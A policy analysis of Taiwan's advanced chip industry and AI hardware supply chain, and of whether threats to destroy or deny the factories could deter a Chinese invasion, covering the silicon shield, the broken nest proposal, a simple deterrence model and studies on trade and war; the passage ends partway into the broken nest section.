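# Chip Factories and AI Hardware as Military Targets in a Taiwan Conflict: The Deterrence Arguments and the Objections

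## Taiwan's chip factories and the basic ideas of deterrence

Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, makes most of the world's advanced computer chips and almost all of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). China claims the island as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Strategists therefore ask what would happen to the factories in a war, and whether that prospect could help prevent one. Some think the factories already protect Taiwan, because an invasion would wreck an industry China relies on. Others want Taiwan or the United States to openly threaten to destroy the factories if China invades. Critics say that China would not believe such a threat or would attack anyway, and that the threat would turn Taiwan's people against the countries that support it.

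### The dispute over Taiwan

The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China on the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China withdrew to Taiwan, which held its first direct presidential election in 1996. The United States moved its recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979 and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026) explains that the act directs Washington to supply Taiwan with arms for its self-defence and to keep the capacity to resist force against the island, but leaves open whether American troops would fight. Under this policy, called "strategic ambiguity", Beijing has to plan for an American intervention, but Taipei cannot count on one. China's leader, Xi Jinping, promises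 to "strive for peaceful reunification" but "will never promise to renounce the use of force". President Trump added to the uncertainty during a summit in Beijing in May 2026, when he told Fox News that he was not looking to travel 9,500 miles to fight a war, and that he was holding back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he called "a very good negotiating chip". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress the next month that US policy had not changed.

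### From design to data centre

Developers of the most capable AI systems need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

Nvidia is the best-known chip designer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei also design their own chips. Most of them own no factories. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Taiwan's own designers had a projected 18.7% of the world market for chip design of all kinds in 2025, second to the United States, according to Tung's *Taiwan at the Core* (2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the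 island's importance, but most of the book's figures come from market researchers and Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute.

A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing process with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a smaller number means a newer process. AI processors moved from 4 towards 3 nanometres during 2026. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines. ASML and TSMC are both chokepoints, meaning suppliers that nobody can soon replace.

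TSMC's market share depends on how the market is defined. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts the company's share of world foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for South Korea's Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. The research firm IDC (2026) uses a broader definition of the industry and expects TSMC's share for the year to be 44%.

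Taiwan's share of advanced chips is usually put higher, at about 90%, as in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026). Epoch AI also credits TSMC with roughly 90% of advanced fabrication. A TrendForce forecast that Tung reproduces put TSMC at only 69% of advanced capacity at the end of 2025, with Samsung at 21% and Intel at 10%, but it counted 16-nanometre processes, which are about a decade old, as advanced. AI chips come from the newest few generations, where Samsung and Intel trail, so 90% is the better guide for them.

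Most of these figures are shares by company, so TSMC's include its plants abroad. In late 2025, more than 90% of its total capacity was still in Taiwan, as was an even larger part of its advanced output. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to keep about 85% of the company's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80% in 2036, even with the factories being built in Arizona. How those factories affect deterrence is a separate dispute.

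An AI processor is of little use without fast memory beside it. The standard kind is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. South Korean firms dominate HBM production. Taiwan has no HBM brand of its own, though the American company Micron treats the island as a core production base. Micron planned to raise its HBM output across all its sites from about 55,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 85,000 in 2026.

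Packaging then joins the processor and memory. TSMC's method, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections, which is why Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* calls CoWoS capacity a "critical chokepoint". Taiwan's share of packaging and testing for all types of chips fell from at least 55% through 2021 to a projected 48.1% in 2025. But in December 2025, all of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were still in Taiwan. The company's Arizona fab could make advanced wafers, but TSMC was still seeking permits for its first US plant to package them.

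How long chip shipments could continue in a crisis depends on which production steps stop. Epoch AI estimates that the processor leaves fabrication about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. If fabrication alone stopped, work already under way could sustain shipments for roughly four months, or closer to two if packaging stopped too.

Finally, manufacturers mount the chips on circuit boards and build the boards into servers, which go to data centres around the world. Taiwan is also strong at this stage, though I know of no good figure for its world share.

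Data-processing machines, the customs category that includes servers, made up 33.5% of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports between January and August 2026 (Chatterjee, *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?*, 2026). Some server work is moving overseas, but an analyst cited in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to keep high-value server work despite overseas shifts* (2026) expects the more valuable parts, such as making boards for AI processors, to stay.

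### Five ways to make a chip plant a target

People who discuss chip plants as targets can mean very different acts, by different governments.

Under the "broken nest" proposal of 2021, Taiwan would destroy its own chip plants as an invader closed in. This is a scorched-earth policy, in which a country under attack destroys what the attacker might want.

The United States could strike the plants to keep China from capturing them. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, has argued for destroying them and compared this to Britain's sinking of the French fleet after France surrendered to Nazi Germany, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive*. The physical result might be the same as under the broken nest strategy, but the United States would be bombing a partner's property, perhaps against that partner's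 government's wishes.

A third group of proposals would stop the fabs without explosives, either by disabling the machines remotely or by having foreign suppliers stop providing parts and service. The Council on Foreign Relations article favours cutting off supplies. It argues that Taiwan's fabs cannot run for long without equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so Washington could leave China with idle fabs by barring those firms from helping. A remote shutdown would take effect at once, whereas a supply cut-off would take effect as machines wore out.

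China could also strike the plants itself, either during a wider bombardment or to deprive the United States of chips. Taiwan's defenders could then no longer threaten to take the factories away from Beijing.

Lastly, China or the United States could hit chip plants or data centres on the other's territory. The best-known argument about data centres comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* and has little to do with an invasion of Taiwan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

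The law of war does not treat all these acts alike, and neither does the theory of deterrence.

### Punishment, denial and credibility

Deterring an attack means persuading a government that attacking would leave it worse off than holding back. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm, such as sanctions or strikes on its homeland, that would outweigh its gains. Deterrence by denial makes military success unlikely. For example, sea mines and anti-ship missiles on Taiwan's coast could stop an invasion fleet from landing.

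The purpose of destroying the chip plants is denial of gains, which means ensuring that a successful conqueror cannot use what it has captured. Destroying them would not stop the invading fleet. It can also be a punishment, because Chinese companies buy chips from Taiwan in peacetime, and China would lose those supplies as well as the factories it had hoped to capture.

Deterrence depends on credibility, or how far the other side believes that a threat would be carried out. Threats to destroy the factories are less credible because Taiwan would be acting after deterrence had already failed, and would be wrecking the core of an economy in which exports account for about 70% of output. Chinese planners might reasonably expect Taipei to hesitate. A government can respond by preparing the destruction in advance or by taking the decision away from people who might hesitate, but such preparations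 risk an accident.

Deterrence also requires a promise not to carry out the threat if the other side holds back. If Chinese leaders expected to lose access to Taiwan's chips whatever they did, the prospect of losing them in a war would give them no reason for restraint.

A threat to destroy Taiwan's chip factories may be useful even if it fails to deter an invasion. Deterring the war and limiting what China gains from winning it are separate aims, and an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other. An American official might doubt that the threat would frighten Beijing and still want the factories kept out of Chinese hands after an invasion.

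### A simple model of the decision to attack

A single inequality can hold most of these arguments. Suppose that China attacks if

p(V + G) − C − L > S

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds. V is the political value of Taiwan to China's leaders, and G is what they would gain from captured factories. C is the harm the war would do to China, including through sanctions and any fighting with the United States. L is the chip supply that China would lose through war. S is the value of leaving things as they are, excluding the chips that China gets in peacetime, which L already counts.

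V and G are inside the bracket because China gets them only if it wins. L is outside because a war could stop the factories whoever won. For instance, Taiwan imports almost 98% of its energy, so a long blockade might halt production even if no factory were damaged. American export controls reduce L because they already keep TSMC from making certain chips for some Chinese firms. But Huawei reportedly used proxies to get its Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC, and many other Chinese firms face no restriction.

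Rearranging the terms gives the lowest chance of success at which an attack looks worthwhile:

p > (S + C + L) / (V + G)

Some invented numbers show why the disagreement over V and G matters. Suppose S is 5, C is 40 and L is 10. If V is 100 and G is 10, China attacks once its chance of success passes 55/110, or 50%. Without the factories, G falls to zero and the threshold rises only to 55%. If V is instead 60 and G is 50, the threshold is still 50% with the factories but about 92% without them. A threat to destroy the plants is therefore a powerful deterrent only if China wants Taiwan largely for its chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that it does not, because China's wish to control Taiwan is older than the chip industry and would be just as strong if the island were "a poor, agrarian society".

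The threat deters less if Beijing doubts it. If Beijing thinks the chance that the threat would be carried out is q, the expected prize shrinks from G to (1 − q)G, and the value of attacking falls by p × q × G, where p is the chance that the attack succeeds. With the first set of numbers, and p and q both at 50 percent, the value of attacking falls by 2.5 units, while the political prize is worth 100.

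The proposals differ in the terms they are meant to move:

| Proposal | Intended effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Taiwan destroys its own plants | Lowers G; raises L if the plants would otherwise have survived and kept supplying China |
| The United States strikes plants in Taiwan | Lowers G and may raise L, as above |
| Remote shutdown or a supply cut-off | Lowers G; may raise L, but less if the plants can restart |
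| China strikes plants in Taiwan | China gives up G and accepts a higher L, which pays only if harm to its rivals has a value of its own |
| Strikes on plants or data centres in the other's territory | An American threat raises C; a Chinese threat may keep the United States out, which raises p and lowers C |

Ordinary military defence and the possibility of American intervention both lower p and raise C. The claim that Taiwan's chips already protect it, often called the silicon shield, rests mainly on L and partly on America's own reasons to intervene. Competition over AI can affect S. If Chinese leaders expected a rival's AI to leave them steadily weaker, waiting would look worse, and an attack that once seemed too risky might look acceptable.

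The model organises the arguments but cannot forecast a war, because nobody can measure V and Chinese leaders may not decide by calculation. It also treats the terms as independent when they are not. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that talk of destroying TSMC would make Taiwanese people less willing to resist. If that is right, the policy both lowers G and raises p, which could make an attack more likely.

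## How dependence on Taiwan's chips might prevent a war

The journalist Craig Addison proposed the idea of a silicon shield in the *International Herald Tribune* in September 2000. According to McKinney (2024) in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, Addison argued that Taiwan's chips, like Kuwait's oil, were so important that the United States would intervene to protect them. McKinney adds that by 2021 China had come to depend on Taiwan's chips too.

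The shield, if it works, therefore deters China in two ways. The United States needs the chips, which makes it more likely to fight for Taiwan. China needs them too, so it would lose more in a war even if no other country joined in. Taiwan's leaders sometimes make both arguments, according to Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint. In the previous section's model, American intervention lowers p (China's chance of success) and raises C (the harm that war does to China), while China's dependence raises L (the chips it would lose).

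The two mechanisms can change independently. If Chinese firms stopped buying chips from Taiwan while American firms bought more, the deterrent from American dependence would get stronger and the deterrent from China's own dependence would disappear.

### America's stake

Advanced AI has made it easier to argue that the United States depends on Taiwan. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, called the island "indispensable" to Washington's AI ambitions in a *Foreign Affairs* article in November 2026, according to Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026). Benard and Feith make much the same case to Americans in *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance*. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* (2026), reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply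 chain partners in Taiwan and that OpenAI turned to TSMC to make its first in-house AI chip.

But having a large stake in Taiwan doesn't commit the United States to defending it. The State Department answered Lin's article with a statement about trade and investment that called Taiwan America's fourth-largest trading partner and welcomed TSMC's new spending in the United States. President Trump's remarks during the Beijing summit in May had been even cooler.

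The US government may also doubt that it could win. A paper from Brookings (2026) notes that the government's 2025 National Security Strategy concedes that its military cannot maintain deterrence along the "first island chain", the line of islands off East Asia that includes Taiwan, without help from allies. It is unclear what those allies would contribute. If Chinese leaders think that America wants to save Taiwan but can't, America's interest in the chips will do little to deter them.

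The comparison with Kuwait also has a weakness. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, but the oil was still in the ground afterwards. A battle for Taiwan could stop the chip plants for years, so an American president who badly needed chips might try to keep them coming through a settlement instead of fighting.

Defense Priorities argues that belief in the shield has probably contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending. Fan (2026) reports in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says* that David Feith, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's place in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future, but that underinvestment in asymmetric defence (relatively cheap weapons, such as mines and mobile missiles, that a small force can use against a big one) would be concerning. If voters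 in Taiwan spend less on weapons because they trust the chips to protect them, China's chance of success goes up, and the shield makes Taiwan safer only if its deterrent effect outweighs that increase.

### Inputs that a conqueror cannot seize

The usual account of the shield relies on the value of TSMC's plants, but that value also gives China a reason to take them. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, accept this and look for a different deterrent. They argue that if TSMC could make leading-edge chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, the incentives would favour an invasion, because China could seize the foundries, run them and jump to the technological frontier.

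TSMC relies on foreign suppliers. Its EUV machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, which needs light sources and optics from the German firms Trumpf and Zeiss, respectively. Most chip design software is American, and many of the specialty chemicals are Japanese. An army that captured the foundries would not capture these suppliers, and Pham and Scholten argue that production would fail if any one of them withdrew. They call the arrangement a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made a similar point when he said that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

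Older arguments that trade discourages war were based on how much two countries trade. Pham and Scholten think that what they trade matters more, especially whether the buyer could get it by conquest or from another supplier. In the Second World War, Japan could seize Indonesia's oil fields and use the oil. By the same reasoning, a country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is more vulnerable to attack than one that exports $1 billion of lithography optics that nobody else can make.

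In the model, the foreign suppliers mainly lower G, the value of captured factories, and a low G deters only a government that wants the factories. But a cut-off could also affect plants on the mainland, since China's own chipmakers buy foreign machines, software and chemicals. That would raise L and matter even to a government with no interest in TSMC. A cut-off would also require several governments to act together. Pham and Scholten worry about this because American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, and the threat to withhold ASML's machines won't work unless the Dutch government takes part.

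Pham and Scholten also concede that the deterrent works best against a full invasion. If China blockaded Taiwan or tried to paralyse it by other means, suppliers would have to decide how to respond even though nobody had seized a factory. Pham and Scholten think the threat could still work if governments said in advance which Chinese actions would bring retaliation and which reversals would end it.

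There is a separate dispute about whether Chinese engineers could ever run captured plants without foreign help. McKinney expects that they would eventually find a good enough solution.

### What research on trade and war has found

The claim that trade prevents war goes back at least to Montesquieu in 1748. It is hard to test because wars interrupt trade, friendly countries trade more and fight less, and neighbours both trade and fight more. Simply comparing how much countries trade with how often they fight therefore cannot show whether trade prevents war.

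Pham and Scholten tested their own version of this argument in a journal article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). They compared international crises using qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome, in this case whether a crisis escalated. They conclude that global value chains, in which production of one good crosses many borders, on the whole promote peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it.

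The method suits a subject with few wars and many possible causes, but it doesn't measure how much supply chains reduce the risk. Because every case is already a crisis, the result is about whether crises get worse. That is the right question for a blockade that might turn into an invasion, but the result is little help in explaining how crises begin.

*The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trade itself reduces conflict, using data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014 and the spread of air freight as a natural experiment. Cheaper air transport helped some pairs far more than others, for geographical reasons unrelated to their politics. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, co-written by one of the study's authors, gives two examples. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometres, but the direct air route is under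 3,000, so aviation brought the two much closer together. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route and gained little. If pairs like Lithuania and Iraq went on to trade more and fight less, trade is a good candidate for the cause.

Feng and colleagues found that doubling the trade between two countries reduced their probability of militarised conflict by roughly 30%. Countries that traded more also had less intense conflicts, and their governments were less likely to see each other as rivals. Feng and colleagues repeated the test using the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia, and got the same result. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries whose risk of conflict fell most.

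This is the best evidence that trade can prevent wars, and it includes China. But the natural experiment relies on pairs of countries with long, roundabout sea routes, while Taiwan and China face each other across a strait. An older study by Lee and Pyun offers some reassurance, since it found that trade between two countries promotes peace more strongly when they share a border, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?*.

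Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, is less encouraging about this pair. Ito combined trade figures with a database of militarised disputes, which range from threats to full-scale wars, for 1976 to 2014. Ito then tested whether the link between trade and peace depended on the countries' political systems, controlling for anything that stayed constant about a pair of countries, such as their distance apart, and anything that affected one country in a given year.

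Ito reports that doubling trade goes with a 0.05% fall in disputes. That figure is in percentage points, because Ito's model estimates the probability of a dispute, whereas the 30% is a share of the existing risk. Ito counts 1,178 disputes in 267,344 observations, or 0.44%, so a fall of 0.05 points is a reduction of roughly a tenth.

Even this smaller effect applies only between two democracies. When one country is authoritarian, as with China and Taiwan, Ito's coefficients imply an effect about a quarter as large, which would cut the average risk by around 3%. Ito detected no effect between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters and companies can punish a democratic government for fighting an important trading partner, while the Chinese Communist Party doesn't have to win elections.

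Ito also tested the effect of supply chains by measuring how much each country's exports relied on parts from the other. When one country in a pair was authoritarian, supply chains had nearly three-fifths of the effect they had between democracies, while ordinary trade had a quarter of its effect between democracies. This fits Pham and Scholten's argument that shared production restrains governments better than ordinary trade does.

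In another of Ito's tests, however, the restraining effect of trade disappeared when the country that took the military action was authoritarian. This test weighted trade by how concentrated a country's trade was on a few partners. Neither test singles out goods that have no substitute. Ito's results are also weaker evidence of cause than those of Feng and colleagues, because Ito tried to find a natural experiment of this kind, could not make one work, and instead compared disputes with trade in earlier years.

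### How much of the cost of war comes from trade

Economists have also tried to calculate what a war would cost the countries that fight it. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, built a model of a dispute between the United States and China. A country's opportunity cost of war is the gap between what its people could consume in peace and in war:

opportunity cost = log C(peace) − log C(war)

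C here stands for real consumption, not for the harm to China in the earlier inequality. Each leader also has a private view of how bad, or even how welcome, a war would be. To settle the dispute peacefully, the leaders announce how much war would hurt them, and the one with more to lose makes a concession. Both therefore have a reason to understate the harm. If both understate it too much, the talks collapse and they fight. The more a war would hurt the two countries combined, the more room there is for a deal, and the more likely peace is.

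Mayer and colleagues then used real trade figures to estimate the losses from a war. The American loss peaked in 2014 at 14.4% of consumption. Most of this came from their assumption, based on past wars, that fighting would cut output by 13%. Lost trade accounted for only about 1.3 percentage points. For China, losing exports mattered more than losing imports.

If that is right, the shield adds a modest amount to a cost that would be huge anyway. But the model probably understates the effect of chips, because it divides the economy into broad sectors and assumes buyers can switch suppliers to some degree. It also assumes the United States and China are at war with each other. If America stayed out, China's other losses might be smaller, and the loss of chips would make up more of the total.

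### One dispute, and the example of Russia

An average over thousands of pairs of countries can show whether trade usually makes war more or less likely, but not how likely a war over Taiwan is. Suppose the chance of one in the next decade is 10%. If the estimate from Feng and colleagues held for this pair, doubling its trade would lower the chance to 7%, and halving its trade would raise it to about 14%. Those are large differences, but the 10% they start from has to come from something other than the trade data.

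The average may also be wrong for this pair. Most disputes in such databases are threats, shows of force and clashes, and Ito's figures include only 90 cases in which a state's actions reached the level of war. Few disputes are about whether one side should exist as a separate state. A government that would tolerate a quarrel over fishing rights to protect its trade might accept terrible losses over what it regards as its own territory.

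Russia sold much of its gas to Europe but still launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The invasion shows that a leader can accept large economic losses for a political aim, though one war does not refute a claim about probabilities. Neither the Feng study nor the Ito study includes the invasion, because the data in both end in 2014.

Pham and Scholten think Russia's trade was the wrong kind to deter a war. Russia sold energy, which it could redirect to other buyers with manageable disruption, and what it could capture in Ukraine, such as farmland, gas and neon, would still be useful after a conquest. China would risk losing inputs that it can neither replace nor capture. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Russia also relied on imported Western electronics and machinery, and the prospect of losing them did not deter it.

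The CSIS article lists Europe's reliance on Russian gas among its examples of trade that creates a weakness others can exploit. Chinese leaders might likewise hope that countries that need Taiwan's chips would press for a quick settlement rather than a long war.

### Do chips matter to Beijing?

The most common objection to the silicon shield is that China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. Hsiao argues that Beijing wants unification regardless of any economic benefit the island might bring, and that Xi has tied his personal legacy to it. The earlier Council on Foreign Relations article on threats to destroy TSMC also argued that China wanted Taiwan when the island was poor and agrarian.

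McKinney, who co-wrote the broken nest proposal and so has a stake in the answer, replies that this misunderstands deterrence, because chips can affect whether China invades without being the reason it wants Taiwan. China has wanted the island for 75 years and has not invaded, because the costs have outweighed the benefits. Chips have been part of that calculation for the last 25 years. An invasion is more attractive if China expects a windfall and less attractive if it expects to lose computing power.

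McKinney's reply is logically sound. The age of China's aim is evidence that V, the political value of Taiwan, is large and doesn't come from chips, but it isn't evidence about L, the loss of chips. In the model's first set of invented numbers, V was 100, the factories were worth 10, and China attacked once its chance of success passed 50%. If China had no chips to lose, so that L fell from 10 to zero, it would attack at about 41%. The loss of chips therefore matters even to a government whose motives are almost entirely political. China would also bear that loss in full whether it won or lost, whereas it would gain the value of the captured factories only if it won.

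But the reply doesn't show that the effect is large. A small added deterrent prevents a war only if Chinese leaders would otherwise narrowly decide to invade. If they think an invasion would probably fail, they will hold back whether or not China depends on TSMC, and if they come to believe they are about to lose Taiwan for good, the prospect of a few years without advanced chips may not stop them.

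So it matters what Chinese leaders think, but the public evidence is thin. McKinney offers two examples. In June 2022, Chen Wenling, an economist and former director of the research office of China's State Council, or cabinet, said that China should seize TSMC to protect its industrial security if the West imposed sanctions on it like those against Russia. Later that year, the columnist Chen Feng described Taiwan's chip industry as a possible "springboard for China's economic transformation". McKinney admits that such examples may not settle anything. They show that well-known people in China connect chips with taking Taiwan and can say so in public, but neither person was setting policy.

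The Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles China's policy towards the island, denies that unification is about TSMC. In December 2021, after the broken nest proposal came out, the office's website carried a full-page rebuttal. This denial is also weak evidence. Beijing presents unification as the recovery of national territory, so it would be unlikely to describe it as an attempt to seize a chip company. If Beijing did fear losing Taiwan's chips, it would also have reason to play down their importance, because admitting the fear would encourage others to threaten the supply.

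American leaders have made confident claims on equally little evidence. In a 2024 interview with Bloomberg, Trump predicted that fear of losing the chip plants, which he called the apple of Xi's eye, would make China hesitate to bomb Taiwan. McKinney, who would benefit from agreeing with Trump, thinks the prediction may be overstated.

China's actions may be more informative than statements by its officials and economists. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made abroad, including by TSMC. Hsiao argues that a government that intended to capture TSMC's capacity would not cut its own AI industry off from it. Pham and Scholten note that self-sufficiency in advanced chips was also a central aim of China's 15th Five-Year Plan.

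Hsiao's reading is plausible, but a government that expected a war, or the sanctions that might come with one, would also want to stop relying on Taiwan beforehand. L is shrinking under either explanation. China's purchases restrain it only while it is making them and expects to be able to continue.

Taiwan may speed up the decline in China's dependence on its chips. In June 2026 its government was considering limits on AI chip sales to China to align its rules with America's (The Business Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align with US*, 2026). Leaders in Taipei were uneasy about restricting the industry that had made Taiwan's stock market the fifth largest in the world. Such limits may be justified on other grounds, but they would leave China with less to lose in a war.

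Pham and Scholten cite figures that give China about 15% of the world's high-end AI computing power, against 74% for the United States. They also report that Chinese work on EUV machines still faces serious problems with yield and reliability, and they cite assessments that China will have a working machine of its own no earlier than 2030. Even if China's dependence on Taiwan's chips is declining, it could help deter an attack for some years yet.

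### Factories in Arizona and elsewhere

Many people in Taiwan fear that the American half of this deterrent will weaken too as TSMC builds abroad. TSMC's planned investment in the United States reached $265 billion in July 2026, when it added $100 billion for factories and packaging plants in Arizona. In September 2025, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked for much more, saying that Taiwan should move half of its chipmaking capability to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, answered that Taipei had never made such a commitment, "nor would we agree to such conditions". Asia Times links the refusal to a belief among Taiwanese people that the world's reliance on their chips helps protect them. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) warns that Washington treats Taiwan as a production base it can move elsewhere, and that Taiwan risks being hollowed out if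 it stays passive.

The fear is well founded, because a country that can make its own chips loses less if Taiwan falls and so has less reason to fight for it. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to be less willing to make sacrifices to defend Taiwan if it makes enough chips at home to get through a war.

The Taiwanese government forecasts that only about a fifth of TSMC's advanced capacity will be outside the island even in 2036, and losing the rest would still be a disaster for American AI companies. The Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, considers American fabs unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future, because demand is growing as well. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029, but Hsiao points to shortages of labour and water and doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference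 in time. Feith mentioned factory permits as another obstacle. Factories abroad will therefore probably reduce America's stake in Taiwan only slightly over the next several years.

The Arizona plants barely affect China's side of the calculation. They would be unlikely to keep supplying Chinese customers during a war over Taiwan, so China would lose about as many chips as before. But China would gain less power over the United States by seizing or stopping the plants in Taiwan, because American companies would have another source. This matters if one of China's motives is to hurt its rival. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that taking Taiwan could wipe out America's best hope of keeping its lead in AI. If so, the Arizona plants reduce that risk.

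The investment may also strengthen the American commitment. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on chips could reinforce the shield by deepening America's interest in Taiwan's security. This argument is stronger if the new plants need Taiwan than if they replace it, because an Arizona fab gives its American customers another reason to care what happens in Taiwan only if it depends on engineers, parts and packaging from there.

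Pham and Scholten similarly distinguish "friendshoring", which spreads production among allies, from reshoring, which brings all of it home. They don't object to a TSMC fab in Arizona, because the other chokepoints would still be in Europe, Japan and elsewhere, but they do object to rebuilding the whole chain inside the United States. US policy mixes the two approaches. The government presses for factories at home, but in December 2025 it also launched Pax Silica, an initiative for secure chip supply chains. Its declaration has 25 signatories, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. Taiwan takes part but has not signed.

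A government might go too far in cutting its dependence, according to the model by Mayer and colleagues. Higher tariffs on Chinese goods reduce what the United States would lose in a war with China, which improves its bargaining position, but they also make both sides less careful to avoid war. If the danger of war is low, the best American tariff in the model is 8%, compared with 13% for a government that ignores the risk of war. Once the chance of settling a dispute peacefully falls below 60%, preparing for war becomes worth more than preserving the incentive to avoid it, and the best tariff rises back to 13% or more. These figures are for trade between the United States and China, not for chips from Taiwan, but the dilemma is the same. Moving factories out of Taiwan would reduce the losses from a war but may make one slightly more likely.

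### Could the shield draw America into a war?

In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) of Defense Priorities welcomes TSMC's factories in the United States but fears that they could help drag the country into a war, the opposite of the worry in Taipei. So much Taiwanese investment could give America a sizable interest in protecting Taiwan, and may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure that protection. He argues that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan cannot justify going to war with a nuclear-armed China, which cares far more about the island than most Americans do.

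Goldstein grants that a chip plant in America should in theory make the country less dependent on foreign supplies in a crisis. If so, the plants give Washington more freedom to stay out of a war over Taiwan. The investment would commit the United States to defending Taiwan only if its political effects, such as jobs in Arizona and companies that lobby for Taiwan, outweighed this greater freedom. So far there is little sign of that. TSMC had already promised to invest $165 billion before July 2026, and Trump still held back Taiwan's arms package that May.

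The broader point is harder to dismiss. America's stake deters China by making American intervention more likely. If China attacks anyway, the same stake makes a war between two nuclear powers more likely. Whether that is a good bargain for the United States depends on how well the deterrent works:

chance of a US–China war over Taiwan = chance that China attacks × chance that the US intervenes if it does

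Suppose that China has a 10% chance of attacking Taiwan and that America would intervene in 40% of cases. America's risk of war is then 4%. If its stake in chips raises the chance of intervention to 60%, the chance of an attack has to fall by more than a third, to below 6.7%, before America is safer. Its risk of war would be 3% if the chance of attack fell to 5%, but 4.8% if it fell only to 8%.

Taiwan would be better off in either case, because it is less likely to be attacked and more likely to get help. This explains why Taipei promotes the shield so eagerly, and why an American could accept that the shield works and still not want to take part in it. But Goldstein's conclusion does not necessarily follow. The United States has other reasons to care about Taiwan, including its alliances with Japan and the Philippines, and might enter the war even if it had no interest in the chips. In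 that case, a stronger deterrent would mostly prevent attacks that America would have had to respond to anyway.

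## Threatening to destroy the factories if China invades

The silicon shield relies on a side effect of war, which the broken nest proposal would turn into a deliberate threat. Jared McKinney, who taught strategy at the US Air Force's Air University, and Peter Harris, a political scientist at Colorado State University, made the proposal in late 2021. Datacenter Dynamics reports that their article was the US Army War College's most downloaded paper of the year. News reports often confuse their proposal with the American ones, in which the United States itself would ensure the factories were destroyed.

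### The broken nest proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021) begin *Broken Nest* with the judgment that China's armed forces could probably overrun Taiwan even if the United States intervened. An unnamed Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that China aimed to win in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. This is one person's account of a very ambitious goal, but the paper's argument requires only that Chinese leaders are increasingly confident of winning.

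If they are, an American threat of war is a poor deterrent. Beijing may doubt that Washington would risk a nuclear war over Taiwan, or may expect to win. Building up American forces would mean an arms race against a country that is much closer to Taiwan and cares more about it. Even a victory would leave the United States guarding the island indefinitely, because China would still want it.

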